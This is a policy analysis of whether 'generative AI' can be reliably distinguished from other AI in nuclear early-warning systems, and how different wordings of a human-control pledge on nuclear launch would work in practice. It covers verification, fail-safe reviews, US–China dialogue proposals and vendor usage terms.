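An ordinary neural image classifier usually calculates its final probabilities with the same formula as a generative model, so an officer who sees "launch, 0.77" can't tell which kind of model produced it.

The number also has the same weaknesses in both cases. It doesn't mean that 77 out of 100 such alerts are real launches, unless somebody has checked the model against past cases. The three probabilities also have to add up to one, even if the real cause was none of the three, such as an exploding meteor. With the generative model, though, an operator could remove the limit on its answers and ask what else the flash might be.

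Researchers already use generative language models directly as text classifiers, and *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) cites several studies that do so.

### Scores against specialised models

Published results are mixed on whether general models are already better than specialised ones at reading sensor data. If they were, engineers would have little reason to keep separate classifiers, and the distinction between generative AI and other AI might disappear in practice.

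*Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (Mallya, Gigi and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on satellite data that included wavelengths outside the visible range. The researchers turned the satellite's bands into six pictures and explained in the prompt how they had made each one. Without any further training, the model identified the type of land use in 69.1% of images in a standard ten-category test, up from 66.3% with the ordinary colour picture alone. Models trained on that dataset score above 90%. In a harder test, where an image could have several of 19 labels, Gemini found only 38% of the correct labels.

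In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) further trained Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, on a small amount of vision data to create Vision Banana. To find the roads in a photograph, a user asks Vision Banana to paint every road pixel one colour, and ordinary software then converts the colours into labels.

The table compares these general models with rivals that had not trained on the test's dataset and with specialist models that had. The overlap score is the area that a model's outline shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover.

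| Task | General model | Rival not trained on the dataset | Specialist trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellites (accuracy, %) | Gemini 2.5: 69.1 | CLIP: 59.9 | Above 90 |
| Labelling street scenes (overlap) | Vision Banana: 69.9 | SAM 3: 65.2 | SegMan-L: 84.2 |
| Outlining an object described in words (overlap) | Vision Banana: 73.8 | SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro: 73.4 | X-SAM: 83.8 |
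| Outlining each object separately (combined score) | Vision Banana with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 47.5 | OWLv2: 24.6 | SAM 3 with Llama 3.2: 61.2 |

The general models beat the untrained rivals but lose to the trained specialists by ten points or more. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) similarly reports that specialised models are more efficient and more accurate on familiar data, while image generators given only a prompt do relatively better on unfamiliar data and on tasks that need reasoning. It is hard to say which matters more for nuclear warning, because engineers can train a specialist on recordings of past missile launches, but a real attack might not look like them.

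General models seem to be weaker on infrared images, which matter most for detecting launches. On *IF-Bench* (2025), a test with 680 questions about 499 infrared images, multimodal models still struggled with fine detail. A distant target may fill only a few pixels, and Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *IRSTD-Agent* that existing multimodal models have trouble locating such targets precisely. Their agent zooms in on parts of the image and uses tools to propose, check and reject candidates. They report that it beats the other vision-language models they evaluated, which is easier than beating specialised detectors.

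Wider tests on satellite imagery also found weaknesses. *OmniEarth* (2026) ran 19 vision-language models on 28 tasks and found persistent gaps. *Landsat30-AU* (2025) found that neither the specialised satellite-image models nor the reasoning models it tested were consistently competent on images of Australia. One reasoning model had the second-best score for answering questions, but its long captions contained the most invented detail.

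*Benchmarking Spatiotemporal Reasoning in LLMs and Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how well language models could track a moving object from sensor readings given as text. It compared them with the extended Kalman filter, a classical algorithm that updates its estimate of an object's position with each new reading. The filter beat most of the models, but surprisingly, those designed to reason step by step often outperformed it when the readings included both distance and direction. These were small, artificial problems, so the result doesn't mean that a language model could run a warning radar.

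For now, engineers have good reason to use specialised models for detection because they are more accurate. But a specialised detector may itself be derived from a generative model, and in such cases the tests for telling generative AI apart from other AI start to fail.

### Training objective

The first of five possible tests is whether training taught the system to generate data. It would classify the language-model summariser as generative, but not the neural image classifier.

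This test fails for JinSight, an infrared detector that Yuan, Li and colleagues developed mainly at a Chinese military university (*Understand Before Detect*, 2026). They took a generative vision-language model and trained it to answer questions about infrared images, such as how many targets an image contained and where they were. It learned as language models usually do, by predicting each token of the correct answer from the image, the question and the tokens before it. They then removed the part that generates text and connected the remaining image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to a detector.

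The finished detector takes in an infrared image and marks the targets. It can't generate text, but it learned most of what it uses to interpret infrared scenes through generative training. Yuan and colleagues claim that the overlap score improved by over 14% on a set of images taken from the ground, the air and space. They mention uses such as traffic monitoring and drone defence, but not missile warning.

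A drafter could try to fix the test by applying it only to the last stage of training. JinSight would then not count as generative, but many chatbots might not either, because developers usually finish training them by rewarding good answers instead of having them predict text.

Generative models can also influence a detector through its training data. According to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), one team used a version of GPT-4 to write descriptions of where small targets were, and used this text to improve a separate detector. An inspector could not tell from the detector's training objective that a generative model had been involved.

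### Architecture

Nearly all large language models use an architecture, or arrangement of parts, called the transformer. A transformer is a neural network that relates every part of an input to every other part. Many image classifiers and infrared detectors are also transformers, so a test for transformers would cover far more than generative AI.

A narrower test is whether the system contains a language model. *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a radar detector that does. The detector converts a sequence of radar echoes into tokens, discards the uninformative ones and passes the rest to a language model already trained on text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues adjusted only the model's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a workable range. Most of the model's settings therefore still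 come from training on text, although it is used to detect targets at sea.

The test also depends on how much of a system the inspector examines, because the same image encoder can be part of a generative chatbot or a non-generative detector.

Hybrid systems are even harder to classify. OrbitGuard monitors objects in orbit under a US defence contract. It combines handwritten rules with predictive models and a planner that learned by trial and error, according to *MSBAI wins DoD contract to accelerate OrbitGuard for space situational awareness* (Oxford, 2025). MSBAI's founder said it "isn't 'just generative AI'", which doesn't settle whether part of it is generative.

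### Form of output

The output test is whether a system produces new text, images or code. It is the easiest of the five to apply because an inspector doesn't need to know how the system works. But it misses a multimodal model limited to three answers, because the model's output then looks like any classifier's. It also counts Vision Banana as generative because it produces a new picture every time, even though the picture only encodes labels.

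The test can also miss content generated partway through a process. *IF-Bench* proposes a method in which an image-editing model converts an infrared picture into an ordinary colour one, and a multimodal model then examines both. The user sees only the final answer. If the editing model added a detail that the sensor never recorded, the answer could be wrong and the user would have no way of knowing why.

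Old software can also count as generative AI under this test. A program with handwritten rules can fill in a template and print "Launch detected at 04:12, confidence 0.93". A drafter could exclude such programs by adding a requirement that the system produce text nobody wrote in advance.

### Breadth of tasks

One could instead ask whether a system can do many tasks, including ones its developers did not plan for. Chatbots can, but so can some models that generate no text or images. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) compares several that learned from satellite images. DINOv3 learned from 493 million of them by training one network to match another's description of the same picture. RemoteCLIP learned which captions belong to which images. Such models turn a picture into a set of numbers that engineers can reuse for many purposes.

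Some generative models are also narrow, such as one that only makes artificial missile tracks for exercises. A breadth test therefore identifies foundation models, a category that overlaps with generative AI but isn't identical to it.

### Use

The last test classifies a system by what people use it for, regardless of how it works. A system counts as generative if they use it to write reports or propose options, but not if they use it to detect or measure something.

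An agent that calls a classical program does not fit this division. *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (Ahmad, Zaman and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a simulated radar. An operator types a request, and a small language model picks the signal-processing methods, sets their parameters and runs them. The classical programs do all the arithmetic. In the paper's tests, the agent needed both these programs and radar-specific instructions to make reliable decisions and avoid made-up numbers. This is a measurement system, but a generative model decides how it measures. If the model chose the wrong method, the classical program would correctly calculate something other than what the operator asked for.

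A language model can also do a job that older software already does. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025), a language model assigned interceptors to incoming threats in a simulation, a task usually given to optimisation algorithms. A test based on use would have to treat the model and the algorithm alike because they do the same work. That may be sensible policy, but the test would no longer distinguish between technologies.

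A language model can also help write a weapon's software without being part of the weapon. In Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer of the US Space Force's procurement arm, says much of AI's power lies in "using AI to make other tools". Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* says that language-model assistants point out possible timing conflicts in the software of a missile interceptor. If a language model wrote the code of the fixed-rule launch system, the finished launcher would contain no AI, and a person could read every rule in it. It would be just as dangerous as a launcher programmed by a person.

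A rule could also cover the tools that programmers use, but it would then apply to much ordinary software. It would make more sense to review and test the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### What militaries have disclosed

No public source documents a generative model in a nuclear warning system, though a secret one could exist.

Machine learning more broadly is already part of American missile warning. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted a new version of FORGE, the ground system that processes missile-warning data, for use by a warning squadron in Colorado. In *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, Oxford (2025) quotes a director of the contractor, SciTec, as saying FORGE had "AI/ML throughout the stack". He credited the system with detecting more threats sooner but did not say which kinds of model it uses. Agahi also describes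 software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify missiles, which sounds like a classifier.

A Pentagon project comes closer to the multimodal case. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, asks for software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports on space and missile threats. The software should deliver results within five seconds, preferably two, to both human operators and automated command systems, with alerts that can support fully automated workflows. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as help for overworked missile-defence crews, and neither text says that it would be part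 of nuclear warning.

The call lists machine learning, computer vision and several other techniques, but does not mention generative AI. A contractor could propose one multimodal model for everything, or separate classifiers for each sensor and one language model for the reports. The Pentagon appears willing to accept either, as long as the system meets its requirements for speed, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. A rule that applied to only one design would affect which contractor could win the contract, even if both systems gave an officer the same alert.

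In an article, the Space Force's Space Systems Command gives a missile-warning tool as an example of what its most specialised AI tools could do. The tool would tell operators what type of missile they are tracking. The article says that tools for particular professions often start from a general foundation model with extra training. If engineers built the missile-warning tool this way, it might be another case like JinSight.

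The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* found job advertisements for AI engineers to work at or with US Strategic Command, including one for integrating AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. The article does not identify any generative model in the warning system.

### The case for keeping the distinction

The term "generative AI" can still be useful despite these difficult cases. A town can require bicycle lights after dark even though nobody can say exactly when dusk becomes night. If it needs more precision, it can set a time, such as half an hour after sunset. A pledge could likewise list a few borderline systems as covered or not covered.

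Generative AI also still has features that an inspector can observe. An ordinary chatbot accepts requests its developers did not anticipate, answers in free text and has learned from very broad data. The inspector could type in an unusual request. A language-model summariser connected to an ordinary prompt would probably attempt an answer, while an image classifier or JinSight's finished detector would have nowhere to type it. This check takes minutes and does not require access to the code.

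Such a rule might encourage contractors to remove the part of a model that writes text. That would be a good result if the aim is to stop officers from being swayed by fluent but false reports. If the aim is to keep out models whose reasoning nobody can trace, removing that part would achieve little, but then the rule should also cover ordinary neural classifiers.

A more serious weakness is that engineers can hide a general model behind a simple screen. A warning console might offer only the answers "launch", "glint" and "fire" while a full multimodal model runs behind it. An inspector would take the system for a classifier, and a later software update could turn it into a chatbot. Inspectors would have to examine the installed model as well as the console. A government can require this of its own contractors, but hardly of a rival. The Pentagon already asks for documentation of models and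 training data in its call for proposals.

### Which tests still sort most systems?

The table applies the five tests to the difficult cases. "Yes" means the system would count as generative AI under that test. The architecture test used here is whether the system contains a language model or an image generator. The answers are judgements, and some would change with different wording.

| System | Training objective | Architecture | Output | Breadth | Use |
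|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JinSight's finished detector | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Marine radar detector built on a language model | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Multimodal model limited to three answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for the model, no for the console | No |
| DINOv3 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Radar agent that runs classical programs | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Fixed rules written by a language model | No | No | No | No | No |
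| Program that fills in a report template | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The tests disagree on six of these seven systems, but they agree on most of the simpler ones. All five tests would exclude the fixed-rule launch system and the neural image classifier, and include a summariser built on a general language model. They disagree on the radar tracker only if the training test uses the textbook meaning of "generative".

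A system's output is the best single test of whether it is generative, and the test works better when combined with whether the system accepts open-ended requests. Together, the tests exclude the template program and DINOv3 but still cover chatbots and summarisers. They miss a multimodal model limited to three answers, which is acceptable only if the limit is hard to remove.

Training objective and architecture are poor tests of whether a sensor system is generative AI, because some detectors that only mark targets now use generative training or language-model components. Breadth is useful supporting evidence but can't identify generative AI by itself. The use test gives sensible answers, but it classifies tasks rather than systems, so a drafter who relied on it would be writing a rule about functions.

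None of these tests can permanently classify the multimodal agent. It might only label images one day, then write strike options the next after an administrator changes its permissions. An inspector could say what a particular installation was able to do when they inspected it, but would have to check again after every change.

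## How would different wordings of a pledge work in practice?

A pledge that covers only one type of system is difficult to apply when the types are hard to tell apart. How much this matters depends on the wording. The four clauses below are illustrations for comparison, and no government has proposed them.

- Generative AI clause: "We will not use generative AI, meaning models that can produce new text, images or code, to inform, make or execute a decision to use nuclear weapons."
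- AI clause: "We will not use artificial intelligence, as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401, to inform, make or execute a decision to use nuclear weapons."
- Human-decision clause: "Whatever machines we use, we will not launch or detonate a nuclear weapon unless an authorised person decides on that strike at the time and a person acts to carry it out."
- Combined clause: "Whatever machines we use, we will not launch or detonate a nuclear weapon unless an authorised person decides on that strike at the time and a person acts to carry it out, and we will label anything a general-purpose model produces for that person or their advisers, show the original sources beside it and have a trained officer check it first."

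A model counts as general-purpose here if it can do many tasks its developers did not specifically build it for, even if the officer's screen offers only three answers. In an international text, negotiators would have to replace the American statute with something like the OECD definition, which would give nearly the same results.

| Test system | Function | Generative AI clause | AI clause | Human-decision clause | Combined clause |
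|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule launch system | Making and executing | Allows | Probably allows | Bars | Bars |
| Statistical radar tracker | Informing | Allows | Bars, on a literal reading | Allows | Allows |
| Neural image classifier | Informing | Allows | Bars | Allows | Allows |
| Neural image classifier wired to a launcher | Making | Allows | Bars | Bars | Bars |
| Language-model summariser | Informing | Bars | Almost certainly bars | Allows | Allows, with duties |
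| Multimodal agent | Informing | Bars | Bars | Allows | Allows, with duties |
| Multimodal agent | Making | Bars | Bars | Bars | Bars |
| Multimodal agent | Executing a person's order | Bars | Bars | Allows, if a person also acts | Allows, if a person also acts |

### Where the clauses cover too much or too little

The generative AI clause would still allow a government to automate a launch with relays or with an image classifier wired to the missiles. It also would not cover a classifier used in a warning centre.

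At the same time, the word "inform" makes the pledge too broad. It is meant to stop an officer from briefing the president with a machine-written summary, but it would also stop an analyst from using AI to study escalation in peacetime, which Peters recommends. An agency that used a language model to translate a newspaper article might break the pledge years later if the article shaped an estimate that reached the president. A drafter could fix this by covering only material prepared for the person deciding and their immediate advisers. Barring an AI agent from transmitting orders would disrupt little, because existing equipment already transmits them.

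The AI clause would ban the classifier and, read literally, the radar tracker. The United States could not honestly accept it today because its missile-warning ground system already uses machine learning. Deleting "inform" would solve that problem and bring the clause close to Senator Slotkin's proposed ban. Like that ban, it would not cover a relay-based launcher.

The human-decision clause bars every automatic launcher. The words "at the time" rule out the defence that leaders made the decision when they switched the system on. The words "that strike" rule out a single general approval that lets autonomous weapons choose when and where to strike. The clause still allows automatic fuzes and automatic systems that call off a strike.

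Perimeter is a borderline case. It satisfies the clause if Yarynich was right that a duty officer decides whether to press the button, and if Russia has authorised the officer to decide. Some people would find it unacceptable to leave that decision to a junior officer in a bunker. A drafter could require a decision by the head of state or a legal successor, but this would forbid any plan to retaliate after all of them were dead. US commanders held advance authority for that situation for decades.

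The human-decision clause has a larger gap at the informing stage. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Her subject was military targeting in general. But a president with ten minutes to decide and a machine-written page to go on would be in much the same position, and the clause would still treat the resulting order as a human decision.

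The combined clause deals with this for the summariser and the agent, because officers could compare their output with the original sources. It imposes no such duties for the use of the classifier or the tracker, which may be too little. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer, told the same hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs. This applies to classifiers as much as to language models. But a tracker revises its estimates too often for an officer to check each one, so thorough testing beforehand is a better safeguard for trackers.

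The duties could also cover too much. If staff used a model to correct the grammar of every briefing, nearly every page would carry a label and readers would stop noticing the labels. An exemption for spelling and layout would help. The officer's check is harder to justify when a missile is minutes away, but that is also when an error would matter most. If there is no time to check the model's output, the safest course is to leave it out of the briefing.

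### What could a rival check?

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but their images can't show which software a computer is running. Two kinds of software can run on identical computers and display the same words, and a technician can replace one with the other in minutes. Inspectors could test a model and record a digital fingerprint of its file, but they would need access to the nuclear forces' computers to confirm that the same file was running there. Governments are unlikely to give a rival that access, because a rival that knows the software can look for ways to attack it.

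Outside experts also see verification as a problem. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, makes recognising the difficulty of verification one of five principles for using AI in nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States, and found official positions so unclear that it considered technical, media and industry reports crucial for comparing them. The European think tank cep, in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, calls for internationally verifiable commitments on military AI. A clause that depends on the type of software would be the hardest to make verifiable.

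A government could instead publish its procedures, including who may give the order and who has to confirm it. It could let visitors see that the computers running a language model have no cable to the equipment that transmits launch orders. It could also demonstrate a required human action, for example by having two crew members enter codes and turn keys, then showing that nothing happens if one refuses.

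This kind of evidence suits the human-decision clause, because it concerns people and hardware. But it would not prove that the government had no second route to a launch, such as the Soviet Perimeter system. In 1985, a Soviet general could have given visitors a genuine demonstration of an ordinary command post without revealing anything about the buried antenna near Moscow. Outsiders can sometimes detect such a system's hardware, as Blair did when he traced the test of a command rocket, but the rocket's flight looks the same whether or not an officer pressed a button first.

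A rival would find it almost impossible to check compliance with the extra duties in the combined clause, because they concern what happens to a document inside a secure building.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can let its own cleared experts examine what it would never show a rival. In *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, Berghofer (2025) recommends regular "fail-safe" reviews of this kind. Fail-safe measures are meant to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon, even when part of the system fails.

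The idea is much older than modern AI. In a 1958 memorandum, the US Air Force's chief of staff described launching bombers that would not continue to their targets unless someone specifically instructed them to, so they would not attack if communications failed. Perimeter reverses this principle, because lost communications are one of its conditions for launching.

The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission conducted the first between 1990 and 1992. According to Berghofer, it led to at least one concrete change, when the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered the second in the defence act for fiscal year 2022 because of new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The reviewers finished shortly before Trump returned to office in January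 2025. By October 2025 his administration had not commented publicly on the findings, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet been briefed.

In both cases the reviewers had access to classified information but did not belong to the nuclear forces. Reviewers like these could check even the generative AI clause, because they could examine the installed software and ask engineers how they had trained it. Their findings would be useful to Congress, but a rival would learn little more than that a review had taken place. Two reviews in more than thirty years is far too few for software that suppliers may update every month, so a rule on general-purpose models would need a check at each major update.

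France is an example of what a government can publish. Its defence code sets out how the government controls the nuclear deterrent, including how the chain that keeps the weapons secure is separated from the chain that carries out orders. The government also reports to parliament on this system. Berghofer says this discloses no national secrets, and suggests that France explain the system to the other parties to the NPT. Britain has no single public document of this kind.

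In Berghofer's most ambitious proposal, the five recognised nuclear powers would explain to each other how they prevent new technologies from interfering with nuclear command and control. They would begin with a glossary, because "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian. The exchange would be voluntary and a government could mislead the others, but they could at least question a specific public account.

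### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Two proposals from September 2026 address a danger that none of the four model clauses covers. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University, set them out in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson and Jiang both belong to an unofficial US–China dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

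According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes banning AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. An AI agent that disabled a rival's warning network could frighten that rival into launching, even if people made every nuclear decision on both sides. None of the model clauses would prevent this, because they cover only how a government handles its own weapons.

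Both experts wrote their rules for AI, so a computer worm that follows hand-coded instructions might fall outside them. Requiring a human decision for any cyberattack on nuclear command and control would be safer. Jiang's ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons has the same gap as the AI clause.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. This would go further than the dialogue's earlier work. According to Brookings (2025), participants had found the lack of shared definitions limiting, and they published a glossary in August 2024. But Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US China AI dialogue* reports that, for the glossary's first six terms, the teams compared what each side meant and did not try to agree on a definition.

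The word "meaningful" may be a poor starting point, because an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that it has lost meaning as states have fought over it. SIPRI (2025) suggests that governments investigate the precise level of human control they require and set clear red lines. They could define human control over a launch by three conditions: the person deciding can see what each sensor detected, has the authority to refuse, and can prevent the launch by doing nothing. The last condition is the easiest to demonstrate and would exclude Perimeter as Blair describes it.

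Jiang's other main proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents, which would help only if officials answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls during the February 2023 spy balloon incident. Neither government has publicly endorsed either expert's proposals.

### Acceptance, durability and existing equipment

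| Clause | Could a rival check it? | Would states accept it? | Would it outlast new technology? | What would it disturb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Hardly at all | Unlikely | Poorly | No known nuclear system, but chatbots in nearby offices |
| AI | Hardly at all | Very unlikely while it covers informing | Fairly well, if the definition stays current | Warning software that uses machine learning |
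| Human-decision | Partly | More likely than the others | Well | Perimeter, if nobody in the bunker can refuse |
| Combined | Partly for the decision, hardly for the duties | Easier as a national rule than as a treaty | Well for the decision, less well for the duties | Briefing software and staff routines |

Governments would find the human-decision clause the easiest to accept, because they have already made similar promises. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself. They have not yet formally committed to renounce one, according to the centre, so a binding clause would still be a big step. China may be open to talks. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms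 Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) expects China to take a more proactive stance, since its 2025 white paper was the first to devote a chapter to fields such as AI.

The AI clause would face the complaint, made by the three Western nuclear powers at the United Nations, that such texts neglect the benefits of AI. The generative AI clause would be open to Russia's objection to undefined terms. It would also be awkward for Washington, because Liang reports that even the Senate committee that wants to ban AI from launch decisions largely supports the Pentagon's plans to use more generative AI. A later government could easily drop the combined clause's duties unless Congress made them law. The Biden administration's similar labelling rule for intelligence probably lapsed after less than two years.

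Perry World House thinks people exaggerate the problem of fast-changing technology. It argues that militaries adopt new tools slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that take years to settle. This argument is convincing for warning systems but less so for chatbots, which officers began using informally. A drafter of the combined clause could put the duties in an annex that governments can revise without renegotiating the rule on launch. The annex could refer to the testing standards that commercial AI companies already use. Perry World House notes that these standards are partly public, so governments could cite them more easily than classified programmes.

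The human-decision clause would affect the least equipment of the four, because no nuclear power except Russia is publicly known to have an automatic launcher. The combined clause would require more work, because staff copy text from one document into another, and the label and source links would have to stay attached until the text reached the president's briefing.

### Company terms of use

A company that sells AI models can set its own limits through a usage policy, which customers accept as part of the contract. Unlike a pledge, the policy covers only that company's models. It could keep a model out of the summariser or the multimodal agent, but would have no effect on a relay-based launcher, a radar tracker or a classifier that the government had built itself. The government could also switch to another supplier.

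A contract has an advantage over a treaty because the company can name the model it is selling, so nobody has to define generative AI. The company can also change its terms quickly when it discovers a problem. However, it may be unable to see how officers use the model on a classified network.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a customer can apply. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use", and the Pentagon then proposed changes to Anthropic's contract. Anthropic rejected them because they would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

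Nuclear use does not appear to have been one of the disputed points. Liang names only the safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, though nuclear weapons may have come up in private. The safeguard on autonomous weapons would have covered a model that chose and launched a nuclear strike by itself, because that model would be part of a fully autonomous weapon. It would not have stopped a model from summarising warning reports for the president.

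The think tank cep regards the dispute as structural and expects similar conflicts elsewhere. One company's refusal also matters less now that the Pentagon has cleared eight AI companies for its most secret networks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the limits on military AI should come from law, not from unilateral decisions by the Pentagon or Silicon Valley. The "any lawful use" policy strengthens that argument, because if Congress enacted the human-decision clause, an automatic nuclear launch would no longer be a lawful use and no supplier would have to permit it.
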